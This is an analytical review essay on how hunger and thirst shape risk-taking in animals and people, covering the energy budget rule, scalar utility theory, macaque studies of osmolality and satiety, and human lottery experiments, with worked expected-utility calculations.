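Leblond and colleagues state in their abstract that the results falsify the energy budget rule. In their discussion, they add the condition that satiety counts as a positive energy budget and deprivation as a negative one.

That condition does not hold. The rule depends on whether an animal can expect to have the reserves it needs, and a hungry animal may. An hour after each session, the food-deprived mice received 2 to 3 grams of chow, which kept their weight steady. A typical session yielded about 1.2 ml of sugar water, or roughly 0.12 grams of sugar. A mouse that pressed only the riskiest lever 120 times would earn the same 1.2 ml on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 ml, or 0.03 grams of sugar, so the choice of lever could not determine whether the mouse survived. Kacelnik and Bateson make a similar point about pigeons, which are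 probably not on negative budgets because laboratories can keep them at 75–80% of their free-feeding weight for long periods.

This defence of the rule also weakens some of the evidence for it. If deprivation does not show that a budget is negative when animals become cautious, it does not show this when they gamble more either. Experiments in which fasting makes animals take more risks support the rule only if someone has compared the animals' intake with their needs, as Caraco did for dark-eyed juncos.

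Leblond and colleagues also object that an animal may never be able to know in advance that the safe option will not be enough. Natural selection could instead have given it a rule of thumb that relies on some cue, such as cold. Kacelnik and Bateson point out that an animal using temperature as its cue might then not register a shortage created by withholding food. They add that there are many models, including one in which the best policy changes from caution to gambling, back to caution and then to gambling again as reserves rise. A supporter can therefore always explain a failed prediction by saying that the experimenter tested the wrong model. Kacelnik and Bateson rightly think that this damages the theory.

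### Eight full switches, then ten

Of the 59 studies in Kacelnik and Bateson's review, 24 manipulated the animals' energy or water budgets. Nineteen of the 24 varied the amount of the reward, and 14 of these found at least some shift towards gambling when budgets were poorer. Only eight found a complete switch between significant risk aversion and significant risk seeking. Four of the eight were Caraco's early experiments or others that used his method, in which larger meals brought longer waits. The other four were the junco experiment with temperature, two experiments on fish and one on shrews. No experiment that varied the delay to food found a convincing shift.

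Even the temperature experiment, the best of the eight, found only a modest effect. The juncos chose the variable station 37% of the time in the warm and 60% in the cold. Kacelnik and Bateson also doubt that the birds knew the odds. An animal needs about 96 trials to estimate a probability of one half to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. Many of the juncos behaved much the same on all three days of testing, which suggests that they had settled on a preference after only eight visits to the variable station.

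Kacelnik and Bateson suspected that the true failure rate was higher than the published one, because journals are less likely to publish experiments that find no effect. In 2013, a later review by Kacelnik and Claire El Mouden found a lower success rate even among published studies. Houston and Rosenström report that only 10 of its 35 studies found the predicted switch.

Body size may explain some of the failures. A small bird stores little energy and can starve overnight, while a pigeon can survive a bad day. In Kacelnik and Bateson's review, small bird species were more likely to respond to a change in energy budget. But the experiments that varied delay all used larger birds, so the review cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of varying delay instead of amount. Size does not explain why the mice gambled less when deprived, because they weigh only a little more than a junco.

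The evidence has also weakened for the general pattern that Kacelnik and Bateson reported, in which animals are cautious or indifferent when amounts vary. Houston and Rosenström list 15 studies in which subjects, including pigeons, rats, jays, several primates and humans, preferred an even-odds gamble to receiving its average for certain. Small changes in procedure can matter as much as hunger. Gorillas and orangutans were risk seeking when experimenters hid a reward under one of several cups, but indifferent when a single cup covered the reward with the same probability. Houston and Rosenström conclude that no simple general account explains animals' responses to risk, whether it starts from evolutionary advantage or from mechanisms in the animal.

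### Lizards, rats and a mock predator

An experiment on an Indian lizard supports the rule. In *Risk-sensitive foraging in a tropical lizard*, Banerjee and Thaker (2025) taught wild-caught lizards that a dish of one colour always held two mealworms and a dish of another colour was equally likely to hold none or four. They then offered 24 lizards two choices every day, and 22 others two choices every third day, with 48 hours of fasting in between. Each lizard had 28 trials, though many trials ended without a choice.

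| Group | Average choices of two mealworms | Average choices of none or four |
|---|---|---|
| Fed daily | 9.9 | 7.3 |
| Fasting for 48 hours | 7.5 | 10 |

The preferences reversed, but both were weak, at about 57% of choices. Banerjee and Thaker did not measure the lizards' energy budgets, and their data suggest that the fasting group was not close to starving. The fasting group ate about as many mealworms as the other group over roughly three times as many days, yet the two groups' changes in body mass did not differ significantly. The experiment shows that fasting affected choice, but not that the lizards gambled because the safe dish would have failed to meet their energy needs.

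Risk-taking can also change while hunger stays the same. Garcia and Wikenheiser (2025), in *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task*, let four rats move between two arenas where sugar pellets fell less and less often the longer the rat stayed. In the risky arena, the researchers cancelled half of the deliveries at random and doubled the rest. A rat that left one arena had to wait in a corridor before it could enter the other. With a 5-second wait, the rats spent less time in the risky arena than in the standard one, but with a 30-second wait they spent equal time in both.

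The longer wait reduced the rats' earnings from about 70 pellets a session to 61, but the researchers gave them extra chow to keep their weight at 85–90% of normal. Garcia and Wikenheiser at one point call the result contrary to the energy budget rule, although the rule predicts more tolerance of risk when food is scarce. The experiment is a weak test of the rule because it used only four rats and their hunger was mild and constant. It is more useful as a warning that a change in how quickly food arrives can alter an animal's choices without altering its bodily state.

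Some experiments on hunger and "risk" test responses to danger rather than to variable payoffs. *Hunger modulates exploration through suppression of dopamine signaling* describes mice that had to approach a mock predator to collect food. The predator charged at them noisily but never harmed them. Sated mice almost stopped collecting food, while hungry mice kept collecting some. Hunger can therefore make mice bolder toward a threat and still make them less willing to accept a variable payoff.

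### Memories that blur with size

Kacelnik and several colleagues instead explain caution about amounts as a side effect of how animals remember them. Their scalar utility theory builds on Weber's law, under which the smallest difference an animal can notice between two quantities grows in proportion to their size. It assumes that an animal recalls a reward of size μ as a random number centred on μ, with standard deviation γμ, where γ is a constant. If γ is 0.3, a typical value for starlings, a bird recalls three seeds as 3 give or take 0.9, and seven seeds as 7 give or take 2.1.

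Suppose the bird has to choose between a certain five seeds and an even chance of three or seven. It draws one memory from each option and takes the option with the larger. A memory of seven seeds is larger than a memory of five about 78% of the time, but a memory of three is larger only about 13% of the time. The bird therefore takes the variable option in only about 45% of its choices, though both options average five seeds. It would be indifferent if the certain option were the geometric mean of three and seven, √(3 × 7), or about 4.6 seeds. The same blurring makes animals prefer variable delays when the odds are even, because they choose the shorter remembered delay.

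This calculation does not include hunger, so a hungry animal and a sated one should choose alike unless hunger changes γ. For even-odds gambles, the certainty equivalent is the same as for a chooser who maximises the expected value of u(x) = ln x. An experimenter who fitted a utility function to such choices would therefore see an ordinary expected-utility maximiser with fixed tastes.

Ants fit this account well. In *Irrational risk aversion in an ant*, De Agrò, Grimwade and colleagues (2021) trained black garden ants to associate one scent with a medium sugar solution and another with a solution that alternated between weak and strong. When the constant solution was 0.55 molar and the variable one was 0.1 or 1.0, which gives the same average, 58 of 64 ants chose the constant solution's scent. When the constant solution was 0.3 and the variable one was 0.1 or 0.9, which has a geometric mean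 of 0.3, the ants split 21 to 19, although the variable solution was much richer on average. When the variable solution had the higher geometric mean, only 56% of the ants chose it, not significantly more than half. The ants had gone without food for four days, but they can survive for more than a week, so De Agrò and colleagues accept that the energy budget rule also predicts their caution in the first test.

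The model fits the mouse data badly. A remembered drink of nothing almost never beats 0.01 ml, and a remembered 0.08 ml almost always does, so the model predicts that a mouse will press the riskiest lever about one time in eight, whether or not it is thirsty. The undeprived mice pressed it about half the time. The 15 studies of risk-seeking animals are also a problem for the model, because it always predicts caution when the odds are even and the options have equal averages.

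Other writers derive caution from Weber's law by assuming that perceived size is a concave function of actual size, so that by Jensen's inequality the average perceived size of a variable reward is less than the perceived size of its average. Houston and Rosenström object that this requires the animal to average its perceptions, which nobody has shown. Evolutionary models don't need that assumption, because natural selection acts on the proportion of animals that survive and breed. An animal's memory may not weight all rewards equally. Suppose it receives a long run of nothing and then an equally long run of two units, an average of one. If recent rewards count for more, it will value the source at close to two, but if the runs come in the opposite order, it will value the source at close to zero.

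Lim, Wittek and Parkinson (2015), in *On the Origin of Risk Sensitivity*, criticise how scalar utility theory gets from blurred memories to choices. An animal that compared the means of its memories would be indifferent to risk, and one that compared the largest values would gamble. The theory predicts caution only because its proponents choose a rule that fits the data, such as comparing the most common remembered values. That rule can also leave an animal with less food, because it favours a certain five seeds over an even chance of four or eight, which gives six on average.

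### A rule that fades far from the threshold

Lim and colleagues defend a revised version of the energy budget rule. Biologists usually ask only which option gives the better chance of survival, and Lim and colleagues ask how much better it is. If one source is perfectly steady and the other makes the total at dusk vary with standard deviation σ, the difference in the probability of survival is

Φ(−|m − k|/σ),

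where m is the animal's expected reserves at dusk and k is the level it needs. The difference approaches one half near the threshold and shrinks to nothing on either side. With a threshold of 100 and σ = 20, the figures are:

| Expected total at dusk | Survival, steady source | Survival, variable source | Advantage of the better source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 100% | 99.9% | 0.1 points |
| 140 | 100% | 97.7% | 2.3 points |
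| 110 | 100% | 69.1% | 30.9 points |
| 90 | 0% | 30.9% | 30.9 points |
| 60 | 0% | 2.3% | 2.3 points |
| 40 | 0% | 0.1% | 0.1 points |

The choice of source makes no difference to the survival of an animal with ample reserves, which will live either way, or of one in a desperate state, which will die either way. Natural selection therefore has little effect on attitudes to risk at these extremes, so indifference there is unsurprising. Lim and colleagues call this the gradual budget rule, and argue that it accounts for many of the results reviewers have counted as failures.

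They add that weak selection does not favour indifference in particular. An animal far from the threshold may be cautious, indifferent or risk seeking with almost no effect on its survival, and something else, such as a chance to breed, may determine which. The revised rule therefore rules out very little unless the experimenter knows how close the animal is to the threshold. The mice's behaviour is compatible with it, but only because neither lever could have affected their survival.

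The gradual rule does poorly on a stricter test, Caraco's experiments with dark-eyed juncos. On the negative budget, a bird could expect to fall 332 seeds short of its needs. If it spent the rest of the day at a station that gave one or seven seeds, the standard deviation of its total would be at most about 25 seeds, so gambling could not have saved it. Yet the birds nearly always preferred the variable station. On the balanced budget, the expected shortfall was only 17 seeds, small enough for gambling to help, but the birds seldom preferred the variable station. A bird that could not tell which side of the threshold it was on might have no clear preference on the balanced budget. But the strong preferences far from the threshold need another explanation, perhaps a rule of thumb suited to wild food supplies, which vary much more than Caraco's feeding stations did.

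### Less to explain, and less evidence against stable tastes

A single sound reversal is enough to contradict the claim that one utility function of the amount gained holds in every bodily state. Among the better-controlled experiments, the cold juncos and the fasting lizards are the best candidates, because they switched between avoiding and preferring the risky option. The many studies that found no switch would not undo that contradiction, but they do suggest that assuming a fixed function will often cause only a small error, and that a shift in one species is a poor reason to expect one in another.

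Those studies are also not good evidence that tastes are fixed, because an animal that has not learned the odds, or barely cares about the reward, may choose the same way in both conditions even if hunger has changed its utility function.

People who explain the shifts by reserves or by state-dependent utility therefore have less to explain, but also less support for any particular account. Hunger made juncos and lizards gamble more and mice gamble less, and some function of total reserves can fit either result.

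None of these experiments tests the axioms of expected utility theory, including the independence axiom. Banerjee and Thaker's lizard study could not even detect a change in an individual's preferences, because each animal was either fasting or fed daily throughout the tests.

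## Thirsty monkeys, and water as a form of wealth

Hours without water are a crude measure of thirst, because animals lose water at different rates and a dry meal can make them thirstier. In *Thirst-dependent Risk Preferences in Monkeys Identify a Primitive Form of Wealth*, Yamada, Tymula and colleagues (2013) measured thirst from the blood of macaques that gambled for water. The thirstier the monkeys were, the less they liked risk. Mice also liked risk less when they were thirsty, whereas juncos liked it more when they were hungry.

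### Thirst in a blood sample

Osmolality is the concentration of dissolved particles, mostly salts, in the blood's water. When a body loses water, nearly the same amount of salt remains in less fluid, so osmolality rises. Laboratories can measure it by freezing blood plasma, because more concentrated plasma freezes at a lower temperature.

Suwa, Kunimatsu and colleagues (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hunger and Thirst in Monkeys*, measured osmolality with an error of about 2 milliosmoles per kilogram. A typical reading is about 300, and an 8 kg monkey holds roughly 5 litres of water, so this error corresponds to about 33 ml of water. The method can detect a day's water restriction, but not the effect of a single sip.

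Suwa and colleagues also showed that hunger and thirst are hard to control separately. Four macaques went without food for 20 hours, with water freely available until the first blood sample, and then ate a dry meal with nothing to drink. The meal lowered the hunger hormone ghrelin to its baseline range in three of them, but raised osmolality. Feeding a monkey to remove its hunger may therefore make it thirsty.

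### Learning the gambles first

Early in training, Yamada and colleagues' monkeys chose at random and consistently violated first-order stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if, for every amount, it gives at least as good a chance of getting that much or more, and for some amounts a better chance. For example, a 50% chance of 0.5 ml dominates a 50% chance of 0.2 ml. Anyone who maximises expected utility and prefers more water to less will choose the dominating option, whether their utility function is concave or convex, so no attitude to risk can explain these early choices.

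The violations went away with training, which suggests that the monkeys had not at first learned what the options offered. Kacelnik and Bateson had the same worry about juncos that had visited the variable station only a few times. A test of the monkeys' response to thirst at this early stage would have measured mostly their confusion about the options.

The trained monkeys were consistent, and on average either risk averse or risk neutral. Their consistency is only modest evidence for the axioms of expected utility theory, because a chooser can violate the independence axiom and still respect dominance. For example, someone who treats a 50% chance as though it were 42% still prefers a 50% chance of 0.5 ml of water to a 50% chance of 0.2 ml.

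Economists often summarise choices like these with a power function, u(x) = xᵃ, where x is the amount gained. The function is a straight line when a is 1 and becomes more concave as a falls. The certainty equivalent of an even chance of 0.5 ml or nothing is 0.25 ml when a is 1, 0.21 ml when a is 0.8 and 0.16 ml when a is 0.6. If risk aversion increases with thirst, the value of a that fits a monkey's choices must fall as its osmolality rises, so no single power function of the amount gained fits all its choices.

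### Bernoulli's beggar

Yamada and colleagues treat body water as a form of wealth, so a thirsty monkey is poor. The idea that utility depends on wealth is as old as expected utility theory. In the eighteenth century, the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli proposed that the utility of money is the logarithm of a person's total wealth. *Neuroeconomics* (Glimcher, 2017), a set of lecture slides by one of the researchers on the monkey study, illustrates this with a beggar for whom 7,000 florins have a utility of 3.8 and 20,000 florins a utility of 4.3.

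Suppose the beggar and a merchant have the same utility function, the base-10 logarithm of wealth. The beggar owns one florin, which has a utility of 0, and finds a ticket with an even chance of 20,000 florins or nothing. Keeping the ticket has an expected utility of about 2.15, so the beggar should sell it for 7,000 florins, although it pays 10,000 on average. A merchant with 100,000 florins should be glad to buy it at that price and end up with either 93,000 or 113,000 florins, because the average of the logarithms of these sums is slightly higher than the logarithm of 100,000.

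Water can replace florins. Let u = ln(W + x), where W is the water that the monkey already holds and x is what it gains. The certainty equivalent c of an even chance of 0 or 300 ml satisfies

ln(W + c) = ½ ln(W) + ½ ln(W + 300), so c = √(W(W + 300)) − W.

A monkey that holds 100 ml values the gamble at exactly 100 ml, and one that holds 1,000 ml values it at about 140 ml, close to the gamble's average of 150 ml. If each can choose a sure 120 ml instead, the first monkey takes the sure drink and the second gambles.

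Other utility functions give different patterns. In the table, t stands for the total, W + x.

| Utility function | Certainty equivalent with 100 ml held | With 1,000 ml held |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of the total, ln t | 100 ml | 140 ml |
| Exponential function of the total, 1 − e^(−t/300) | 114 ml | 114 ml |
| Quadratic function of the total, t − t²/4,000 | 144 ml | 137 ml |
| Square root of the gain alone, √x | 75 ml | 75 ml |

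Yamada and colleagues say that their finding is incompatible with some models of wealth and risk in human decision-making. The finding counts against any model in which wealth has no effect on attitudes to risk, as in the exponential function, or makes people more cautious, as in the quadratic. It also counts against the simplest use of prospect theory, which values each gain relative to the chooser's present position and so predicts the same choice at every level of wealth. The finding is consistent with the logarithm and with many other functions that flatten out as total wealth grows.

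Of the four claims about expected utility, the finding contradicts the claim that a single utility function of the amount gained applies in all bodily states. It does not contradict the axioms, and it counts against stable preferences over time only if the description of an outcome leaves out thirst.

The wealth interpretation is meant to save the claim that one utility function of total holdings fits every state. A logarithmic function can produce a shift in the right direction, but the shift also has to be the right size.

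### Sips are too small for the wealth account

The example uses a gamble for 300 ml, roughly what a monkey drinks in a whole session, whereas a single laboratory gamble is about a thousand times smaller. *Economic risk coding by single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex*, a study from another laboratory, reports an average of 0.3 ml per trial and a daily ration of 20 ml per kilogram of body weight, or 160 ml for an 8 kg monkey.

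With the logarithmic function, a monkey that holds 100 ml values an even chance of 0 or 0.3 ml at 0.1499 ml, and one that holds 1,000 ml values it at 0.1500 ml. No experiment could detect this difference. The difference would still be small if the monkey treated the whole session as one large gamble, because good and bad luck largely cancel out. Over 1,000 such gambles, the total would average 150 ml with a standard deviation of only about 5 ml.

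A function that curves more sharply has the problem that Rabin identified for money. Suppose that a thirsty monkey values an even chance of 0 or 0.3 ml at 0.13 ml, which is mildly cautious. Another 10 ml would add only 0.2% to its body water, so if its attitude to risk depends on total water, that attitude should hardly change over those 10 ml. Its utility function must then be close to exponential over that range, and the exponential that fits is 1 − e^(−1.8x), with x in millilitres. This function reaches 99.5% of its maximum at 3 ml. Unless the monkey becomes risk seeking later, it should prefer a sure 3 ml to a 99% chance of 300 ml.

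Real monkeys don't seem to value water this way. In *Trait and State-Dependent Risk Attitude of Monkeys* (Fujimoto and Minamimoto, 2019), three macaques worked through 1,200 to 1,400 trials a session for about 300 ml of juice. They probably wouldn't have done so if everything after the first few millilitres had been almost worthless to them.

So a fixed function of total body water is a poor explanation of how thirst changes gambles for sips. The same objection applies to a fixed function of total reserves for Leblond and colleagues' mice, whose largest drink was 0.08 ml. Expected utility theory can still accommodate the result if thirst and the size of the drink enter the utility function separately, as initial wealth and income do in Cox and Sadiraj's model. Thirst then directly changes the utility curve for the next sip. This version keeps the axioms but drops the claim that utility depends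 only on total holdings. It is also less informative than Bernoulli's account, because it doesn't predict that thirst should make a monkey more cautious rather than less.

### Body water is not a bank balance

The body regulates its water, whereas money stays in an account until its owner spends it. *New study looks at the impact of fluid restriction on primate welfare*, from NC3Rs, a British centre that works to replace, reduce and refine animal experiments, describes a study of four male macaques. On 14 to 26 ml of water per kilogram a day, the monkeys produced more concentrated urine, and their blood measures of hydration were the same as when they could drink freely. A monkey can therefore receive much less water without becoming poorer by this measure, though it may still be thirsty enough to work for juice.

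Osmolality can also rise without any loss of water. Suwa and colleagues fed monkeys a dry meal that contained salt and a little water. Eating it did not itself take water out of the body, but the monkeys' blood became more concentrated. That rise is reasonable for a measure of thirst, since a salty meal makes an animal want to drink, but it is a problem for Yamada and colleagues' description of osmolality as an objective measure of how much water an animal possesses.

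During drinking, thirst also falls before osmolality does. In *Drinking in rhesus monkeys*, Wood, Maddison and colleagues (1980) deprived monkeys of water for 24 hours and then let them drink. The monkeys slowed down after two to four minutes, before the water had changed the fluid balance in their bodies. If the urge to drink affects risk-taking, a monkey's attitude to risk could change well before its blood osmolality does, and a researcher who took a blood sample at that moment would still class the animal as poor in water.

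### Three monkeys and a lever

As a session goes on, a monkey becomes less thirsty but also more tired, and its latest wins and losses may affect its next choices. *Dynamic prospect theory* (2023) fits the gambling of monkeys and humans with a model that combines prospect theory with reinforcement learning, in which choosers adjust their valuations in response to the rewards they receive. A change in risk-taking over a session could come from such learning rather than from thirst or tiredness.

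Fujimoto and Minamimoto tried to separate the effects of satiety from those of recent rewards. In each trial, a monkey gripped a lever, saw a picture that signaled the reward on offer, and had to release the lever within a second of a spot turning green. The monkeys did not choose between options. Four of the eight pictures signaled one, two, three or four drops of juice for certain, and the other four signaled a 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% chance of four drops.

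Monkeys make more mistakes when they expect less, so the error rate shows how much they value the reward. For the certain rewards, the researchers fitted the error rate as E = c/V + b, where V is the number of drops, and c and b are constants for each monkey. They then used the error rates on the uncertain trials to work out how many certain drops each gamble was worth. They wrote this value as 4w(p), where

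w(p) = δp/(δp + 1 − p)

and p is the probability of winning. A δ of 1 makes a monkey risk neutral, and a higher δ makes it risk seeking. The estimates were 2.5 for monkey ST, 2.7 for KY and 0.37 for HI. An even chance of four drops was therefore worth about 2.9 certain drops to ST and KY, but only 1.1 to HI.

The results fit expected utility theory as well as they fit prospect theory, because every gamble gave either four drops or nothing. Fujimoto and Minamimoto interpret w(p) as a distorted probability, as in prospect theory, and under that interpretation the monkeys violate the independence axiom. But undistorted probabilities and the utility function u(x) = x/(x + δ(4 − x)) give exactly the same values for these gambles. This function is convex for ST and KY and concave for HI. Only gambles with other prizes could distinguish the two theories, and Fujimoto and Minamimoto acknowledge the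 single prize size as a limitation.

To study satiety, they measured the juice a monkey had received so far as a share of its total for the session, and compared the first, middle and last halves of that total. The estimate of δ tended to rise in all three monkeys as they drank more. ST and KY, which already favoured risk, favoured it more, and HI went from risk averse to nearly risk neutral. This agrees with Yamada and colleagues' finding that thirst made monkeys cautious. Bernoulli's logarithmic utility cannot describe ST or KY, though, because it implies risk aversion at every level of wealth.

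The study checked the effect of recent rewards with a regression that used expected reward, satiety and the previous trial's reward to predict whether a monkey would perform a trial correctly. Expected reward and satiety predicted performance for all three monkeys, but the previous reward did so only for KY. Since all three had shifted towards risk, the previous reward is unlikely to explain the shift. The regression did not test the effect of a longer run of good or bad luck, and it predicted overall performance, not the difference between certain and uncertain trials.

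The measure of satiety rises from 0 to 1 in every session, so it cannot be separated from time, and tiredness rises over the session too. But simple kinds of fatigue do not fit the results. If tiredness had multiplied all errors by the same factor, it would have widened the existing gap between certain and uncertain trials, and HI would have looked more cautious. If the monkeys had stopped paying attention to the pictures, all three would have drifted towards neutrality, but ST and KY moved away from it. A more specific effect of time on task remains possible. A researcher could test for it by giving some monkeys water before the session, so that they start less thirsty but not yet tired of the lever or the pictures.

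### Macaques that gamble regardless

Thirst does not affect risk-taking in every experiment. *Nonhuman gamblers*, a review of animal research, describes an experiment by McCoy and Platt in which macaques chose between two targets by looking at one. The safe target gave 150 milliseconds of access to juice, and the risky one gave either more or less than that, with the same average. The monkeys strongly preferred the risky target, whatever their internal state, and the preference grew with the size of the risk. They still preferred it when the chance of the larger reward fell from 50% to 30%, which made it worse on average than the safe target.

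Heilbronner and Hayden (2013), in *Contextual Factors Explain Risk-Seeking Preferences in Rhesus Monkeys*, suspect that this taste for risk comes from the tasks, in which the stakes are tiny, the gambles follow one another quickly, and the monkeys learn the odds from experience. They expect the same conditions to make people and rats gamble too. *Economic risk coding by single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex* compares the tiny stakes to "playing for peanuts", the human tendency to take risks when little is at stake. It mentions only one exception to the usual risk seeking of laboratory macaques, a report of weak risk aversion.

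This makes Yamada and colleagues' cautious monkeys unusual, but it is not evidence against an effect of thirst. Two of Fujimoto and Minamimoto's monkeys favoured risk throughout, and their risk-taking still changed with satiety. McCoy and Platt's result is harder to reconcile with an effect of thirst, though their monkeys may have preferred risk so strongly that any effect was hard to detect.

### Hungry marmosets choose more consistently

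Hunger can also affect how reliably an animal acts on its preferences. Yamada (2017), in *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates*, offered six marmosets (small South American monkeys) pairs drawn from five foods, including apple, banana and sweet potato, with no gambles involved. Each marmoset chose twice from each of the ten pairs in each of three conditions: an hour after the midday meal (sated), just before that meal (non-sated), and at midday after missing breakfast, about four hours without food (hungry).

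Yamada counted how often a marmoset's choices formed a cycle, in which it chose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Such cycles conflict with transitivity, one of the four axioms. Cycles occurred in 15.8% of the possible cases when the marmosets were sated, 15.4% when they were non-sated and 5.4% when they were hungry. Random choices would form cycles in 25% of cases, and people in a comparable experiment formed them in about 4%.

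The marmosets' ranking of the foods did not detectably change between conditions. How often a marmoset picked each food was only moderately correlated across conditions (0.40 to 0.53), and each marmoset made only 20 choices per condition, so the experiment could have missed small changes in taste. Hunger made the marmosets more consistent in choosing the foods they generally liked better. They left both foods uneaten in 1 of 120 trials when hungry, compared with 12 of 120 in each of the other conditions.

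The sated marmosets' cycles need not reveal circular preferences, which would violate the axioms. A marmoset that hardly cares whether it gets apple or sweet potato will pick each some of the time, and a few such picks can complete a cycle by accident. Economists therefore often test a weaker requirement, stochastic transitivity. In one version, a chooser who picks A over B and B over C, each more than half the time, must also pick A over C more than half the time. Two choices per pair are too few to test this.

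Yamada suggests that food may be worth more to a hungry animal, as money may be to a poor person. If all the differences in value between foods grow, the animal chooses the better food more reliably, but its ranking of the foods stays the same. Yamada adds that choices between pairs of foods cannot show whether every food has become more valuable.

An animal that chooses more reliably can also look more cautious, as may have happened with Leblond and colleagues' mice. Experimenters can avoid this mistake by measuring certainty equivalents. The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure amount that an animal chooses over the gamble half the time, and it stays the same however erratic the animal's other choices are.

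## Two experiments on hungry people choosing between gambles

The juncos, mice and monkeys gambled for food or drink, so hunger or thirst could have changed their choices by changing how much they valued the food or drink. But if hunger changes how people choose between gambles for money, the value of food alone cannot explain it. Two laboratories tested this within a few years of each other. In London, men took slightly more risks after a large meal, while in New York, men and women took slightly more risks after going without food and drink.

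### Two hundred pairs of lotteries and a large meal

Symmonds, Emmanuel and colleagues (2010), in *Metabolic State Alters Economic Decision Making under Risk in Humans*, analysed the choices of 19 healthy men of normal weight. Each man came to a London clinic on three mornings, one week apart, after about 14 hours without food. An hour after a first blood sample, he ate a 2,066-kilocalorie meal. He chose between lotteries before the meal on one morning, just after it on another, and an hour after it on the third. The researchers randomised the order and gave the men other tasks at the other times to make every morning equally demanding.

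The men saw each lottery as four equally likely cards, each showing a multiple of £20 from £0 to £100. Two cards showing £60 and two showing £0, for example, gave an even chance of £60 or nothing. In most of the 200 pairs, one lottery was safer and the other had a higher average payoff and a larger variance (the average squared distance of the payoffs from their mean). The men saw the same 200 pairs every week, though none reported noticing, and they were not shown during the task what their lotteries paid.

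The fasting men took the riskier lottery in 37.4% of these pairs, while a risk-neutral chooser would have taken it in most of them. Just after the meal they took it 2.8 percentage points more often (standard error 0.9), or in five or six more pairs out of 200. This increase is unlikely to be due to chance. An hour after the meal the percentage no longer differed significantly from the fasting one, although the men were still less risk-averse than during the fast according to a model the researchers fitted to their choices.

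The model predicts choices from the mean and variance of each lottery. Symmonds and colleagues used it to calculate certainty equivalents for an even chance of £30 or nothing: £8.45 for the fasting men and £9.40 for the same men just after eating. This gamble pays £15 on average, so the risk premium was £6.55 before the meal and £5.60 after it, a fall of 95p, or about a seventh. (The article misprints the fasting certainty equivalent as £8.64 in one place and gives the later premium as £5.50, but its figure for the fall is right.) On these figures, Jarrett (2010) overstated the effect in *How hunger affects our financial risk taking* by writing that the meal neutralised the men's risk aversion.

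We can't use the certainty equivalents to test whether the men obeyed the axioms, because a formula of this kind does not obey them itself. The variance contains the square of the mean, so the formula is not linear in the probabilities. The toss for £30 has a variance of 225, so the fasting man's premium of £6.55 is about 2.9p per unit of variance. At the same rate, an even chance of £100 or nothing, with a variance of 2,500, would be worth £50 − £73 = −£23, so a man who followed the formula exactly would rather have nothing than take that chance. We can still use the formula to summarise which way the men's choices moved.

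### Does the meal's effect match the foraging models?

On average, the men chose variable options more often after eating, whereas the energy budget rule predicts that an animal that has just eaten well should avoid them. This contradicts the claim in Symmonds and colleagues' abstract that the men's attitudes to risk shifted "in a direction consistent with ecological models of feeding behaviour".

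Symmonds and colleagues see this agreement in the differences between the men. An hour after the meal, those whose blood levels of the hunger hormone ghrelin had fallen most tended to choose more cautiously than they had when fasting, and those whose ghrelin had fallen little tended to take more risks. They interpret the fall in ghrelin as a signal of how well the meal met the body's needs. On this reading, a man whose body registered a large intake is like a junco on a positive energy budget.

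They attribute the average rise in risk-taking to satiation. Their curve for the value of energy reserves has four regions. Animals far below the level they need are risk seeking, those near it are risk neutral, those above it are risk averse, and those with very large reserves are neutral again, because extra energy makes no difference to them. A meal could therefore make a man more cautious by lifting him above the level he needs, or less cautious by moving him into the region where extra energy makes no difference. The men with more leptin, a hormone that fat tissue releases in proportion to its size, shifted further towards risk just after eating. This fits the curve if fatter men start in the risk-averse region.

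A curve that allows a meal to move attitudes in either direction is hard to refute, and the satiation account has another problem. A full animal hardly values more food at all, whereas a risk-neutral chooser would value food in proportion to its amount. If a meal reduced the value of money in the same way, the men would have cared little which lottery they received, and their choices would have become more random. Symmonds and colleagues found no such increase in randomness after the meal.

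The timing also casts doubt on their argument that, because the body takes time to register a meal, ghrelin could not influence the choices made just after eating. Average ghrelin was already at its lowest half an hour after the men finished eating, within the hour set aside for that test.

The correlations are weak evidence. In 18 men, Symmonds and colleagues tested whether the shift just after eating correlated with leptin (p = 0.046), body mass index (p = 0.046), body fat (p = 0.073) and the fall in ghrelin (p = 0.69), and whether the shift an hour later correlated with the fall in ghrelin (p = 0.022). None of these meets the threshold of 0.01 that comes from dividing the usual 0.05 by five to allow for five tests. That correction is harsh, since leptin, body mass index and body fat largely measure the same thing. Still, a correlation among 18 men is a poor basis for saying that human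 attitudes to risk follow the foraging models when the average result contradicts the best known of them.

Like Leblond and colleagues' mice, the men were never short of energy in the sense that matters to the rule. They were going to get a large meal whatever the outcome of the lotteries, which paid in pounds. The experiment shows at most that some mechanism that evolved for foraging also affects choices about money.

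### Food, water and dollars

Levy, Thavikulwat and Glimcher (2013), in *State Dependent Valuation*, added food and drink as prizes. At New York University, 55 people, 35 of them women, attended two sessions in counterbalanced order. They ate a full meal with something to drink before one session, and neither ate nor drank for four hours before the other. Nine in ten began both sessions at 10 a.m., so anyone who had not eaten before 6 a.m. had probably fasted since the previous evening.

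In each session the participants made 750 choices. In 450 of them, both options offered the same kind of reward. One option was a certain amount: $2, five chocolate candies (or two crackers, for those who preferred them), or 60 ml of water. The other was a lottery that paid at least that much with a probability of 13%, 22%, 38%, 50% or 75%, and otherwise nothing. The largest prizes were $50, 80 candies or 40 crackers, and a litre of water. In the other 300 choices, participants chose between a certain 50 cents and a chance of food or water.

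Across the three kinds of reward, participants chose the lottery 49% of the time when deprived and 45% when sated. Levy and colleagues also fitted power functions, u(x) = xᵃ, to the pooled choices. The exponent for each kind of reward rose with deprivation, so the curves became straighter and the participants less cautious.

| Reward | Exponent when sated | Exponent when deprived |
|---|---|---|
| Money | 0.59 | 0.65 |
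| Food | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Water | 0.45 | 0.54 |

The change in the money exponent reverses some choices. One lottery offered a 38% chance of $10, against a certain $2. With an exponent of 0.65, the lottery has an expected utility of 0.38 × 10^0.65 = 1.70 and the $2 has a utility of 1.57, so the deprived chooser takes the lottery. With an exponent of 0.59, the lottery's expected utility is 1.48 and the utility of the $2 is 1.51, so the sated chooser takes the $2. For an even chance of $30 or nothing, the certainty equivalent is $10.33 when deprived and $9.27 when sated.

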